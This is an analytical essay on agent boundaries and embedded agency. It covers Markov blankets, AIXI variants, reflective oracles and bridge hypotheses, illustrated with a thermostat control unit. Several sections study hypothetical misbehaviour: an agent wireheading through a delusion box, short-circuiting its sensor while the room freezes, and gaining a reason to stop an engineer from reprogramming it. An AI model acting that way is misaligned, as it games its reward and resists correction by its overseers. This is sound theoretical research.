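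Adding one variable to the model of the room changes the blanket. Suppose a tenant can also turn on the heater by hand. If the switch is on and the estimate is "warm", the tenant probably pressed it. So once we know the switch's position, the tenant's hand tells us something about the estimate. Pearl's definition puts the hand in the estimate's blanket because the hand is another cause of the switch's position, which is an effect of the estimate. But the hand is not part of the control unit's surface. If the modeller leaves out the tenant, the blanket contains only the reading and the switch, though nothing in the room has changed.

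One reply is that the principle's proponents never claimed it could discover things this way, since Friston and colleagues say they define a thing "stipulatively" in terms of a blanket. Beck and Ramstead, who defend the principle, go further and say a blanket only indicates one possible way to divide a system in two. That seems to concede the main point. The mathematics could then describe what follows from a boundary, but we would need another argument to show that the boundary is important.

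Researchers also disagree about whether blankets exist at all in the systems that interest biologists. Raja and colleagues argued in 2021 that some of these systems have none. *One person's modus ponens* (2022) replies that the probability of finding a blanket approaches 1 as a system's number of dimensions grows. But this result is about "soft" blankets, which may leak, and uses an index to measure how far a system is from having a perfect blanket. If cold flipped the chip to "cold" in only 1 per cent of cold cases, an estimate of "cold" alongside a "warm" reading would raise the probability of cold from 0.2 to about 0.21. We could reasonably ignore a leak this small. But if a boundary is a matter of degree, someone has to decide how much leakage is acceptable, and the answer may depend on what the model is for.

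### Where does the mind end?

Philosophers have used the same definition to reach opposite conclusions about the mind. In passages that Clark quotes, Jakob Hohwy uses a blanket to locate the mind's boundary. He puts the input side at the sensory receptors and the output side mainly in the spinal cord, where the brain's predictions about movement are delivered. Once we know the states of this blanket, he says, learning about anything beyond it, including the rest of the body, doesn't help us predict what the system will do. Such a mind therefore can't tell apart two worlds that give it the same flow of input, even if a deceiving demon runs one of them. Similarly, the control unit can't tell its original model of the room from the swapped one.

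Clark accepts that minds and organisms have blankets but denies that any of them is special. A cell has one, and so do the organ that contains it and the animal that contains the organ. He would also draw a boundary around a spider together with its web, or a person together with a notebook. Which boundary we should use depends on what we are trying to explain.

Hohwy finds it unattractive to say that a notebook is both inside a mind and outside it, as something the mind represents. That would require two boundaries, which would imply two overlapping agents in one organism. Clark compares the notebook to a blind person's cane, which, like Bohr's stick, is on the person's side of the boundary only while it is in use. He concludes that there is one agent whose boundary changes. His more extreme example is a caterpillar, whose body, food and way of moving all change when it becomes a butterfly,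 so no single blanket lasts for its whole life. Clark therefore identifies the agent with the process that builds one blanket after another.

The definition supports Clark's claim that there are many blankets. The estimate on the control unit's chip has a blanket made up of the reading and the switch. The chip and the sensor together have another, in which the temperature at the sensor's surface replaces the reading. Pearl's formula does not rank these blankets. Hohwy chooses between them by also requiring that the boundary belong to a system that minimises its prediction errors in the long run. This added requirement, rather than Pearl's formula, then determines which boundary is the mind's.

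Clark's position also has a drawback. If he is right, we can use Markov blankets to check whether a proposed boundary screens off the outside, but not to choose between boundaries that pass. In one experiment he describes, people whose faces had been partly paralysed with Botox were slower to read sentences about emotional events. This suggests that facial movements contribute to understanding such sentences, but it doesn't settle whether they are part of the thinking or only an input to it. Clark says that asking whether the face lies inside the mind's Markov blanket does not help answer this, because which blanket belongs to the mind is the question at issue.

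### Detecting boundaries that move

Friston wrote in 2013 that a candle flame can't have a Markov blanket, because moving gas destroys any pattern of molecules almost at once. Beck and Ramstead reject this conclusion, which they think comes from tying blankets to fixed pieces of matter. When a flame travels along a fuse, its boundary is the point between the burnt and unburnt parts. As the boundary moves, different bits of the fuse belong to it.

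Allowing boundaries to move makes them harder to find. Every microscopic element already has a blanket at every moment, consisting largely of its neighbours just before and just after. Even when blankets stay still, finding them is computationally hard in general, because the number of candidates grows very quickly with the number of components. Beck and Ramstead therefore choose among them using a version of Occam's razor, looking for the division that makes the dynamics of the whole system as simple as possible.

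Their algorithm labels each element at each moment as inside an object, on its boundary or outside it. A small set of large-scale variables summarises the behaviour of each group, and an element's measurements depend only on the variables for its current group. The inside and outside variables can affect each other only through the boundary variables. An element's label can change over time, but not directly from inside to outside. The algorithm searches for the labels and large-scale dynamics that best account for the measurements, favouring simpler dynamics.

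Beck and Ramstead report that the algorithm correctly labelled the components of four systems: a Newton's cradle, a burning fuse, a simulated cell and the Lorenz attractor, a standard example of chaos. These results show that software can track a boundary while the matter in it changes, but they are weaker evidence that the algorithm finds natural boundaries. The systems were simple, and one stated aim was for the divisions to largely match human intuition. The algorithm also assumes that the large-scale dynamics have a blanket, so returning one does not show that one exists.

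The method sorts objects into types by how their boundaries behave over time. Beck and Ramstead say that two agents have the same policy if their blankets have the same statistics. But two control units with different policies could have the same blanket statistics, because agents, like environments, can differ in ways that don't appear in a record of the running system. An experimenter would have to change the readings to detect the difference.

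### An agent made of cells

Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, start with a complete world and build the agent out of parts of that world. Their example is John Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells where each cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. This simple rule is enough for patterns in the grid to carry out any computation.

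To predict a block of cells one step ahead, we need to know the block and the ring of cells around it. For a 10 by 10 block, this ring has 44 cells. To predict the block two steps ahead, we need a ring two cells thick, which has 96. Lewandowski and colleagues call these rings the block's boundaries for horizons of one and two steps.

They define an embedded automaton, which has input cells, internal cells and output cells. One rule updates the internal cells from the input and internal cells, and another sets the output cells. They prove that if, for some horizon, the boundary of the internal cells consists of exactly the input cells, then the automaton faces a partially observable decision process. In this process, the grid supplies the hidden state, the input cells supply the percepts, the output cells carry the actions, and the automaton acts as a policy with a memory. So a dualistic description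 can be exactly true of something that is entirely part of its world.

The proof assumes much of what a method for finding boundaries would have to supply. Someone has already divided the cells into input, internal and output cells, and the input cells must cover the whole boundary. In the example with 44 surrounding cells, all 44 must be inputs, including any that a designer would consider irrelevant. The proof also assumes that the output cells change only in response to the input and internal cells, so nothing else in the world can overwrite an action.

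The definition also fixes the sets of cells. In the Game of Life, patterns called gliders travel across the grid by appearing in new cells every few steps. An automaton that moved this way wouldn't fit the definition, for the same reason that a flame doesn't fit a blanket tied to fixed matter.

The theorem also does not distinguish perception from damage. If a stray glider destroys the automaton's circuits, it arrives through the input cells, and the wreckage is the next internal state. This notion of input is as broad as the one from 1943, which included a kick. The update rule covers every combination of input and internal cell states, but a designer would recognise only some of these updates as forming beliefs.

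An automaton of this kind is also limited by its size. With ten internal cells, it has at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 internal states, so if its input stays constant, it must start repeating within 1,024 updates. Lewandowski and colleagues use this limit to argue that any agent inside such a world is smaller than the world it faces.

### Finding agents by changing the world

A ball in a Newton's cradle has a boundary but doesn't choose anything, so a test for agents must exclude some objects that have boundaries.

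One approach is to measure how much a system's actions are caused from inside it. *When is an action caused from within?* (Juel, Comolatti and colleagues, 2019) traces the causes of actions in simulated agents with at most two sensors, two motors and four hidden elements. The agents had evolved to catch falling blocks of some sizes and avoid others. In the successful agents that had one sensor instead of two, hidden elements contributed more to the direct causes of actions and sensors less. This fits the idea that an agent with poorer inputs has to rely more on memory. But the researchers specified in advance which elements were sensors and motors, so the measure shows how independent an agent is, not where its boundary lies.

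Kenton, Kumar and colleagues propose a causal test in *Discovering Agents* (2022). They define an agent, roughly, as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. Their method pairs each ordinary variable, such as the switch setting, with a second variable for its mechanism, the rule that determines its value from its causes. An experimenter changes one mechanism at a time and observes which others change in response. If the rule for setting the switch changes when the effects of the switch change, the switch setting is a candidate for a decision. A variable counts as one of the agent's goals if changing its mechanism changes the decision rule, even after the experimenter has cut that variable's effects on everything else.

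We could apply this test to the control unit by reversing the heater's wiring so that "on" cools the room. A unit with a fixed program would still turn the switch on after a "cold" reading, and would fail because its rule doesn't respond to the change. A unit that learned from results would eventually start to leave the switch off when the room was cold, so it would pass. The test therefore distinguishes two units that might have produced identical recordings before the rewiring.

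The result depends on which variables and mechanisms the modeller includes. An engineer who knew about the reversed wiring would have written a different program for the fixed unit. If the switch's mechanism includes this design process, and we reverse the wiring before the engineer starts work, the rule changes and the unit passes. The variable that passes is still the unit's switch setting, though the agency we have detected is arguably the engineer's. If the modeller includes only the reading and the switch, there is no heater to rewire, so even the learning unit can't pass.

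## What fails when the agent is part of the world it models?

Dualistic models assume that events like the glider's destruction of the automaton never happen. In *Embedded Agency*, Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant use two characters to show what this assumption leaves out. Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller, so he can treat it as a function from button presses to pixels. He can hold in his head every game he might be playing, and he never has to think about himself, because nothing in the game can alter him. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world and made of the same parts, and her actions are part of what happens in it.

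AIXI is an agent like Alexei. For an agent like Emmy, all four dualistic assumptions can fail: that her channels are fixed, that whatever reaches her comes through them, that the world does not interfere with her computation, and that her hypotheses can omit her.

### An agent that can reach its own sensor

Suppose the control unit gets a reward of 1 for every "warm" reading and 0 for every "cold" one. If it keeps the room warm, the sensor reads "warm" 80 per cent of the time, so the unit earns 0.8 per cycle on average. If it short-circuits the sensor so that it always reads "warm", it earns 1. A unit that maximises reward will therefore short-circuit the sensor and let the room freeze.

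The unit need not have any false beliefs. The sensor is part of the environment, so a dualistic model can treat the short circuit as an action, after which the sensor reads "warm" with probability 1 whatever the temperature. These readings carry no information about the temperature, and a unit that follows Bayes' rule will conclude that the room is probably cold. But the unit's goal depends only on the readings.

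Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, call a device that gives an agent control of its own inputs a delusion box. They compare four kinds of agent, all modelled on AIXI, that differ in what they seek:

| Agent | What it seeks | What the box can supply |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | Reward | The maximum reward in every cycle |
| Goal-seeking | Percepts that show its goal achieved | Those percepts, whether or not the goal is achieved |
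| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its percepts | Percepts that are perfectly predictable |
| Knowledge-seeking | Information about the environment | Nothing |

According to Ring and Orseau, only the knowledge-seeking agent behaves entirely as expected. LessWrong's entry *delusion box* explains that a reinforcement-learning agent would use the box because its utility depends only on its inputs. The same reasoning applies to agents whose goals or predictions concern only their percepts. The knowledge-seeking agent has no such motive. If the control unit has a credence of 0.5 that the room is cold, an ordinary reading would reduce its uncertainty by about 0.28 bits on average, while a reading from the box would not reduce it at all.

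A designer could instead define utility over the agent's model of the world. Hibbard published this proposal in 2012, and *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* defends it by comparison with people, who can judge a future by what they care about now, such as their health and relationships. If the unit's utility depends on the room in its model being warm, the short circuit is worthless, because the room in the model is still cold. This requires an accurate model, but the paper argues that agents with inaccurate models have simpler problems anyway, just as someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself.

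That answer works for ordinary mistakes, but a unit that used the swapped model of the room would try to make the room cold. Model-based utility protects the agent from its own sensor only if something has already connected the states in its model to the right states of the world.

Ring and Orseau also consider a case they call mortality, where the agent's code is part of the environment, which can read and rewrite it. They find that the reinforcement-learning agent then behaves, under reasonable circumstances, exactly like an agent whose only task is to preserve its code. With the delusion box, it can already get the maximum reward in every cycle, so it can lose reward only if something changes the program that uses the box. A short-circuited control unit would have no further use for the heater, but it would have a reason to stop an engineer from reprogramming it.

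### The anvil and the drug

If the world can rewrite the agent's program, it can change the agent's computation without going through the percepts. The anvil and the psychedelic mushroom from the first section both do this, but a dualistic model handles the anvil slightly better.

Solomonoff's prior assigns some probability to the sequence of percepts ending. But AIXI's formula counts only programs that return percepts all the way to the horizon, so a program that stops early contributes nothing, as if the agent's total reward were 0. AIXI will therefore avoid any anvil it foresees if all rewards are positive, but will prefer the anvil to every alternative if all rewards are negative, for example because they represent heating costs. Whether AIXI avoids its own destruction thus depends on where the designer put the zero of the reward scale.

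AIXI may also fail to foresee the anvil. It has received a percept in every cycle so far, so it has never observed its percepts ending. It could infer from accidents to other machines that its percepts might end, but no environment in its hypothesis class contains AIXI's own program, so none can represent the anvil destroying that program.

A drug changes the rule an agent uses to process its percepts, but the percepts keep arriving. Suppose the control unit earns 8 per cycle by following its readings. Using the heater's high setting earns 12 for that cycle, but the extra heat has a one-half probability of damaging the unit's memory. After such damage, the unit always does the opposite of what its readings indicate and earns 2 per cycle.

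A dualistic unit plans as if it will keep choosing the best action. Over ten cycles, it calculates that using the high setting once is worth 12 + 9 × 8 = 84 and never using it is worth 80, so it chooses the high setting. The true value of using the high setting once is 12 + 9 × (0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 2) = 57. AIXI would make the same mistake, because its formula uses a "max" for each later action, as if an undamaged AIXI will be there to choose it.

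A modeller could move the boundary inward, so that the memory becomes part of the environment and damage to it becomes an ordinary event. This helps as long as the heat can't reach some part of the agent, but a physical agent may have no such part.

### An agent on the tape

*Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) gives up the protected part altogether. It first describes a space-embedded agent, which shares its storage with the environment, and then a space-time embedded agent, whose computations are also all carried out by the environment. The environment can modify this second agent and limits its time and space. The paper proposes a measure of intelligence for such an agent that combines Shane Legg's universal intelligence, which scores an agent's performance across many environments, with Russell's bounded optimality, which judges a program by what its machine can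 run.

In this framework, anvils and drugs need no special treatment, because they are changes to the environment like any other. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, object that the framework assumes too little. In its most extreme form, the agent is only a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the environment. They accept that this seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but aren't convinced it is a useful theory of intelligence.

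This account lacks the labelling of cells that Lewandowski and colleagues needed for their embedded automaton. If the agent is just some bits, nothing marks any of them as a percept or a credence, so we can't ask whether the agent follows Bayes' rule. A measure of intelligence may need only to rank programs by their results, much as natural selection does with organisms, but such a ranking gives little guidance about what a good program should believe.

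### A world too large to store

As *Embedded Agency* points out, Emmy can't store even one complete and accurate hypothesis, because she is smaller than the world it would describe. A short program can contain the laws of a large world, as in the Game of Life. But to work out in detail what those laws imply, Emmy would have to store the state of the whole world, including her own brain and everything stored in it.

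The agent's hypothesis class then leaves out the true world, so the convergence theorem for Solomonoff induction no longer applies. Its bound on total prediction error becomes infinite when the true environment has a prior weight of 0.

For example, suppose that "cold" readings occur at random half of the time, but the control unit has room for only two hypotheses, which give "cold" a probability of 0.8 and 0.2. Each "cold" reading multiplies the odds in favour of the first hypothesis by 4, and each "warm" reading divides them by 4, so the odds never settle. When "cold" readings outnumber "warm" ones by four, the unit's credence in the first hypothesis is above 0.99, and when "warm" readings lead by four, it is below 0.01. In the long run, the unit spends most of its time almost certain of something false. It keeps only the weaker guarantee that it will predict nearly as well as its best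 hypothesis, and both hypotheses predict poorly here.

### Knowing what one will do

An agent with unlimited memory would still have trouble if its own action were among the facts it reasoned about. Suppose Emmy can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. If she knows herself well enough to be certain that she will take the $10, then "Emmy takes the $5" has probability 0. The probability of any result given that she takes the $5 is then 0 divided by 0, which is undefined, so she can't compare her options. Levi avoided this by denying that a deliberating agent has credences about which option it will choose. An embedded agent can't easily do the same, because a complete description of its world includes what it does.

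Demski and Garrabrant show that an agent that uses proofs instead of probabilities can do worse. Their example is a program that knows its own code and searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the $5 I get x, and if I take the $10 I get y". It takes the $5 if it finds such a proof with x larger than y, and otherwise takes the $10. Let S be the statement "if I take the $5 I get 5, and if I take the $10 I get 0".

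1. Suppose S has a proof that the program can find. Since 5 is larger than 0, the program then takes the $5.
2. In that case S is true. Its first half is true because taking the $5 yields 5. Its second half is true because, in logic, an "if" statement counts as true whenever its condition is false, and the program doesn't take the $10.
3. A proof of S would therefore make S true, and the program's proof system can establish this.
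4. According to Löb's theorem (1955), a system that can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" can also prove S. So S does have a proof. Given enough time, the program finds it and takes the $5.

The reasoning is circular but valid. More time to think doesn't help, because the program can make this error only if it has enough time to find the proof. Experience won't correct the error either, because the program never takes the $10.

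Probabilistic agents can avoid dividing by zero by giving every action some positive probability. They must then have beliefs about what the world would be like if they did something they almost certainly won't do.

### Predicting actions and percepts together

The most direct way to add AIXI's actions to the facts it models is to have it predict them. In AIXI's hypotheses, actions are inputs, so a hypothesis gains no weight by predicting them. Joint AIXI, the variant that Wyeth and Hutter analyse, treats the whole history a₁e₁a₂e₂… as one sequence and applies the Solomonoff prior M to all of it. To evaluate an action, it conditions on having taken it:

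P(eₜ | history, aₜ) = M(history aₜeₜ) / M(history aₜ)

Joint AIXI then plans as AIXI does. The denominator is never 0, because M gives every finite sequence a positive probability. Hypotheses that predicted the action well gain weight, so acting changes its beliefs about the world before the next percept arrives.

But Joint AIXI's policy is harder to compute than any hypothesis in its class, so its actions come from a process outside that class and the grain of truth is missing again. Wyeth and Hutter found no useful guarantee about the actions, so they asked whether Joint AIXI would still learn its environment in the worst case, where an adversary chooses the actions.

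They chose the simplest environment they could find, one that returns each action as the percept. If the action is 1, the percept is 1, and if the action is 0, the percept is 0. A person would notice this within a few cycles. The argument that Joint AIXI may not runs as follows:

1. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane proved in 2011 that there is a binary sequence in which every second bit copies the one before it, but the probability that M gives to the copies doesn't converge to 1.
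2. If we read the first bit of each pair as an action and the second as a percept, this is a possible history of Joint AIXI in the copying world. Infinitely often, the probability it gives to the true percept is below some fixed level that is less than 1.
3. The probability it gives to the whole run of percepts is the product of these probabilities, so it goes to zero. For example, a hundred factors of 0.9 already reduce the product to about 0.00003.
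4. AIXI's own mixture includes the copying world with some fixed weight, so the probability it gives to the same percepts never falls below that weight, however long the run.

The probability that goes to zero is that of the entire run, so Joint AIXI might still predict most individual percepts well.

Wyeth and Hutter then show that normalising M helps. M's probabilities for the next symbol can sum to less than 1, and normalising rescales them to sum to 1. Under the normalised distribution, the probability of the true percept converges to 1 in every deterministic environment that keeps returning percepts, whatever actions the adversary chooses.

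This also shows what went wrong in the copying world. Rescaling doesn't change the ratio between the probabilities of the right percept and the wrong one, so the wrong percept must already have been losing probability before the rescaling. The missing probability was on the history ending with no further percept, an outcome Joint AIXI repeatedly considered too likely.

Wyeth and Hutter doubt that normalising works for random environments, but they leave the question open. They also don't know whether Joint AIXI would ever produce the harmful sequences, since in practice it would choose its own actions. The sequences being uncomputable doesn't rule this out, because Joint AIXI's actions are uncomputable too. They have shown that the usual proof of learning fails for Joint AIXI, but not that Joint AIXI fails to learn.

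### Hypotheses that contain the agent

The usual proof would work again if the hypothesis class contained the agent. But adding the missing agent to the class can lead to endless further additions, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) explains. Suppose two agents each have a list of policies that the other might follow. If the first agent's actual policy isn't on the second agent's list, we can add it. But this changes the second agent's beliefs and may change its best policy, which may then be missing from the first agent's list. Adding that policy may in turn change the first agent's best policy. The solution has to be a class that already contains the best policies of agents who use it.

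Reflective oracles make such a class possible. In computability theory, an oracle is a device that answers questions no ordinary program can. If AIXI's hypotheses had access to an ordinary oracle, an AIXI reasoning about them would need a more powerful one, and so on up an infinite hierarchy. A reflective oracle avoids this by answering questions about programs that can consult that same oracle, such as whether a given program outputs 1 with a probability greater than some number q.

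An oracle can answer questions about programs that query it without contradiction if it may answer at random when the true probability exactly equals the threshold in the question. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program itself will output 1 with probability greater than one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always output 0, and if it always answered no, the program would always output 1, so the oracle would be wrong either way. But if it answers yes half of the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, which is the case where the oracle may answer at random.

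An agent can use such an oracle to find out which of two actions has the higher expected reward. The agent is then a program that consults the oracle, so it belongs to the class of programs it reasons about. As Meulemans and colleagues recount, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano proved in 2015 that reflective oracles exist. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein then showed that some of them are limit-computable, meaning a program can produce guesses that converge to the right answers, although it can't tell how close it is. Wyeth and Hutter call AIXI with a reflective oracle an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach to embeddedness. In their view, its main limitation is that it still assumes unlimited computation.

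Self-AIXI, which Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023, also predicts its own behaviour. It has one mixture over environments and another over the policies it might be running. It estimates the value of each action by assuming that it will then behave as its self-model predicts, and takes the action with the highest value. These improved choices become part of its history, so the self-model can learn to predict them. Under certain conditions, Self-AIXI converges to AIXI's behaviour even though it plans only one step ahead. One condition is that its own policy is in the class of policies it considers. Catt and colleagues didn't prove that any suitable class exists, but according to Meulemans and colleagues, reflective oracles can provide one.

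A self-model could correct the control unit's mistake about the high setting. If the unit predicts that after overheating it will act against its readings half of the time, then looking one step ahead gives the high setting its true value of 57, and the unit does not choose it. The unit would need some basis for that prediction, such as a prior that gives substantial probability to heat damage.

### When an action is evidence

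Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the environment. Its actions are evidence only about its policy, and its percepts only about its environment, so Meulemans and colleagues count it as a decoupled agent, their term for a dualistic one. They replace the two mixtures with one. Each hypothesis in it is a "universe" λ, which assigns probabilities to the agent's actions as well as its percepts. After taking an action a, the agent updates its weight for each universe before it sees the next percept:

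w(λ | history, a) = w(λ | history) × λ(a | history) / ρ(a | history)

Here ρ is the weighted average of all the universes. The agent then updates again when the percept arrives. If its policy and the environment are independent under its prior, the first update doesn't change its beliefs about the environment, and it behaves exactly like a dualistic agent.

The twin prisoner's dilemma shows how much difference such a prior can make. Two agents each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. If both cooperate, they get 2 each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Whatever the other agent does, an agent gets 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, so under standard game theory each agent should defect.

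Suppose an agent has a credence α that the other agent is an exact copy of it, and otherwise expects the other to cooperate with probability 0.5. Cooperating then implies that the other agent cooperates with probability α + (1 − α) × 0.5, while defecting implies that it cooperates with probability (1 − α) × 0.5. The expected payoffs are:

cooperate: 2 × (α + (1 − α) × 0.5) = 1 + α

defect: 1 + 2 × (1 − α) × 0.5 = 2 − α

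Cooperation is better if α is greater than 0.5. Neither agent's choice affects the other's in any universe. An agent's choice matters to the calculation only because it is evidence about which universe the agent is in.

The agents can come to cooperate without starting out nearly certain that they are copies. Meulemans and colleagues analyse repeated rounds in which each agent cares only about the current payoff. Suppose two copies start with α = 0.3, so both defect in the first round. If policies that defect in that round hold half of the prior weight, matching choices are twice as likely for copies as for independent agents, and α rises to about 0.46. If half of the remaining weight is on policies that defect again, a second round of mutual defection raises α to about 0.63. Both agents cooperate from the third round on.

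The agents never cooperate if their initial α is too low. For example, if policies that always defect against a defector have a total weight of 0.2, cooperation requires an initial α above 0.2 / 1.2, or about 0.17. Meulemans and colleagues argue that a simplicity prior favours a high α, because a description of a universe with two copies of a program needs to specify that program only once. If each program takes 10 bits, a universe with a particular pair of copies has roughly 2¹⁰ times the weight of one with a particular pair of unrelated programs. They also prove that the Solomonoff prior always links policies and environments to some degree.

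Such links usually improve prediction. Averaged over the universes in the agent's prior, a linked prior never predicts worse than a prior with the same beliefs about policies and environments but no links between them. For example, an agent's own choice is evidence about its twin, which an agent without such links would ignore.

Whether the agent should also choose on this basis is more controversial. As in Jeffrey's decision theory, an act's value in this calculation depends partly on what the act indicates. A critic can reply that the twin's choice is already settled or will be settled independently, and that defecting earns more whatever the twin chooses. Meulemans and colleagues answer that this argument treats the choice as an intervention from outside the universe, when it is part of the universe's evolution. But an event inside the universe can have some effects and lack others, so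 their answer doesn't show that an agent should value its acts as evidence. They also say they chose this decision theory partly because it allows new forms of cooperation, which won't persuade a critic who thinks cooperating with a twin is a mistake.

Treating actions as evidence can also trap an agent, much as a dogmatic prior can trap AIXI. Suppose the control unit has always left the heater off and, under its prior, units that turn the heater on are mostly in universes with burst pipes. It then has a reason to leave the heater off even if it is certain that heaters don't burst pipes. Meulemans and colleagues prove that, for any deterministic policy and environment, some prior of this kind makes the agent stick to that policy.

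### What remains idealised

To guarantee that their agents' predictions converge, Meulemans and colleagues need a prior that contains the true universe. This is harder than in a dualistic model, where the true environment doesn't depend on the agent's prior. Here the true universe includes the agent's policy, which depends on the prior, so changing the prior also changes the universe it has to contain. They solve this with reflective oracles and their own construction, the reflective universal inductor, a predictor that can reason about universes containing agents that use the same predictor.

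The resulting agents are uncomputable, and their hypotheses include programs that consult an uncomputable oracle. The agents predict each other consistently only if they all use the same oracle, whose answers someone has in effect worked out in advance. They can represent themselves only because they have unlimited computation, so they don't solve Emmy's problem of being smaller than her world. Meulemans and colleagues expect that any practical approximation would probably lack the grain of truth, and they don't know whether its predictions would get slightly or much worse. They also leave open how an agent could safely rewrite its own program or goals.

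The self-model also does not always affect the agent's plans. The version that plans optimally learns to predict its own actions but ignores these predictions when planning, because it considers every policy it might follow from then on. A control unit of this kind would again value the high setting at 84, even if its self-model correctly predicted the damage. The versions that plan only a few steps ahead do use their self-models, as Self-AIXI does.

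All these agents still receive one percept from a fixed list after each action. A universe assigns probabilities to sequences of actions and percepts, and can do so without describing the agent as a physical object. The control unit could therefore predict exactly when it will switch the heater on and still have no hypothesis about the circuit that the heat might melt.

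## How can a hypothesis about the physical world say what the agent will sense?

Suppose we give the control unit the kind of hypothesis a physicist might write, which describes the room by the positions and velocities of its particles. The description covers the air, the sensor, the chip and the circuit that the heat might melt. But the unit can't yet test the hypothesis, because its evidence is a list of percepts such as "cold" and the hypothesis describes only particles.

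To predict its percepts from a hypothesis about the physical world, the unit needs a bridge hypothesis, which picks out some physical events as the unit's inputs and gives the code that turns them into percepts. For example, the unit might suppose that its percept is "cold" whenever the voltage at a certain pin of a certain chip is above two volts. It could pick out the wrong events, such as the voltage at a pin on a chip in the next room, or have the code backwards, as in the swapped model of the room. To act, it also needs a bridge in the other direction, from its commands to the movements of the switch.

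An agent without bridge hypotheses might treat its percepts as properties of the world and conclude from a sweet taste that sweetness exists in sugar even when no one tastes it. AIXI makes the opposite mistake, in that it receives whatever its environment program prints and has no hypotheses about how its own thinking depends on anything physical. Naturalized induction is the problem of designing a learner that treats its own computations as processes in the world. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, an interview with Daniel Filan, the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy attributes the name to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Nate Soares stated the problem in 2015 as inferring, from sensory data, a universe that contains and computes the agent.

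### Paying for the bridge in bits

A defender of Solomonoff induction can answer that its hypotheses already include bridges. One program in Solomonoff's prior simulates the physics of the room, then runs a routine that finds the right pin and prints its reading. The routine makes the program longer, which lowers the program's weight.

Suppose two programs share the same 500 bits of physics, but one has an extraction routine of 200 bits and the other a routine of 210. Their weights are 2⁻⁷⁰⁰ and 2⁻⁷¹⁰, so the odds favour the shorter program by 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1. If the shorter program reads a sensor in the wrong room and the longer one reads the right sensor, evidence can correct the mistake. If the longer program gives each observed reading twice the probability that the shorter one does, the odds are even after ten readings and 1,024 to 1 in favour of the longer program after twenty.

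Evidence can also show where along a cable the input is. A routine that reads the voltage at the sensor's end gives the same results as one that reads it at the chip's end until a faulty cable flips a reading. After that, only the routine that reads the chip's end matches the percepts. The data therefore favour a routine that reads the last physical event before the unit's program receives its input.

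*Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel, 2021) argues that having to describe the bridge may set practical learners back much more than the bound on prediction errors suggests. Under that bound, the total prediction loss of a learner that uses Solomonoff's prior is at most about 1,000 bits greater than that of any program 1,000 bits long. In one of the paper's examples, an agent gets a reward only if it enters the right password. Each extra binary digit adds one bit to the description of the game but doubles the number of passwords to try, so ten digits give 1,024 possibilities and twenty give about a million. The example is about earning reward, so it doesn't contradict a bound on prediction errors, but it shows that such a bound may be a poor guide to how long an agent will take to learn what to do.

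Kosoy and Appel also argue that the complexity of bridge rules undermines the reason for preferring simple hypotheses. Physicists look for simple laws, but a bridge rule is likely to take more bits than the laws. If a prior penalises the complexity of the whole program, differences in prior probability then come mostly from the bridge rules. Before it sees any data, an agent with this prior finds it about as plausible that it is a clump of dust in outer space as that it is a robot, because the two are about equally hard to specify.

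In their clearest example, someone throws a towel over a camera and every pixel goes black. One hypothesis is that a constant of nature changes when this happens. This is absurd as physics, because the law would have to single out one camera among all the objects in the universe. But a program that extracts the camera's image already contains the code to find the camera. If it can test for an all-black image and change the constant in 20 more bits, its weight is about a millionth of the original program's. If it had to find the camera again, using another 200 bits, the factor would be 2⁻²²⁰. Data from before the first towel cannot count against the modified program.

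A weight of one millionth is still small, and the agent would correct its mistake after one encounter with a towel. But it has to learn this lesson separately for every event that is simple to describe in terms of its percepts, whereas a physicist would take all of them for granted. The agent also can't learn from some of these events, because it won't survive them.

### What does the agent receive after the chip melts?

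The defence can handle a change of sensor. If a technician is going to replace the sensor on Friday, a program can simulate the technician and take its readings from the new sensor afterwards. An anonymous specialist on AIXI argues more generally that AIXI's hypotheses already cover any computable change in how the world produces percepts or carries out actions, because a world with such a change is another computable environment. If damage to a robot swaps its arms, AIXI will believe it moved the left arm, observe the right arm moving, and adjust.

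The same specialist denies that the end of all percepts is a special case. AIXI can represent an environment that returns the observation "black" and a fixed reward forever, and the specialist sees no real distinction between this and receiving no percepts.

However, an agent that can represent an outcome may still think it unlikely. Suppose the control unit's extraction routine prints "cold" if the voltage at the pin is above two volts and "warm" otherwise. Once the chip has melted, there is no voltage, so the routine prints "warm" forever. A routine that also checks whether the chip still works, and prints "nothing" if it doesn't, might take 10 more bits. Both routines have made the same predictions so far, so the odds are 1,024 to 1 in favour of "warm". If the unit gets a reward of 1 for every "warm" reading, it has a reason to melt its own chip.

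Watching other units melt teaches the unit about the physics of melting, but this doesn't help it much in telling the two programs apart, because both can include that physics. They differ only in what they predict this unit will receive after it melts, and the unit can never observe that and then act on it.

The specialist replies that all learners have this problem, including humans. An agent that has never dropped an anvil on itself may not know that doing so is bad, however well it understands its own algorithm. Designers could teach AIXI as parents teach children, by giving it very low rewards when it tries something dangerous. This seems reasonable for dangers the designers can foresee, but people can also learn that anvils are fatal by reasoning. Someone who knows that thinking depends on the brain can infer that a crushed brain will stop thinking, and that theirs would too because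 it is like everyone else's. The unit's extraction routine doesn't support this inference because it is a rule about a single stream of percepts.

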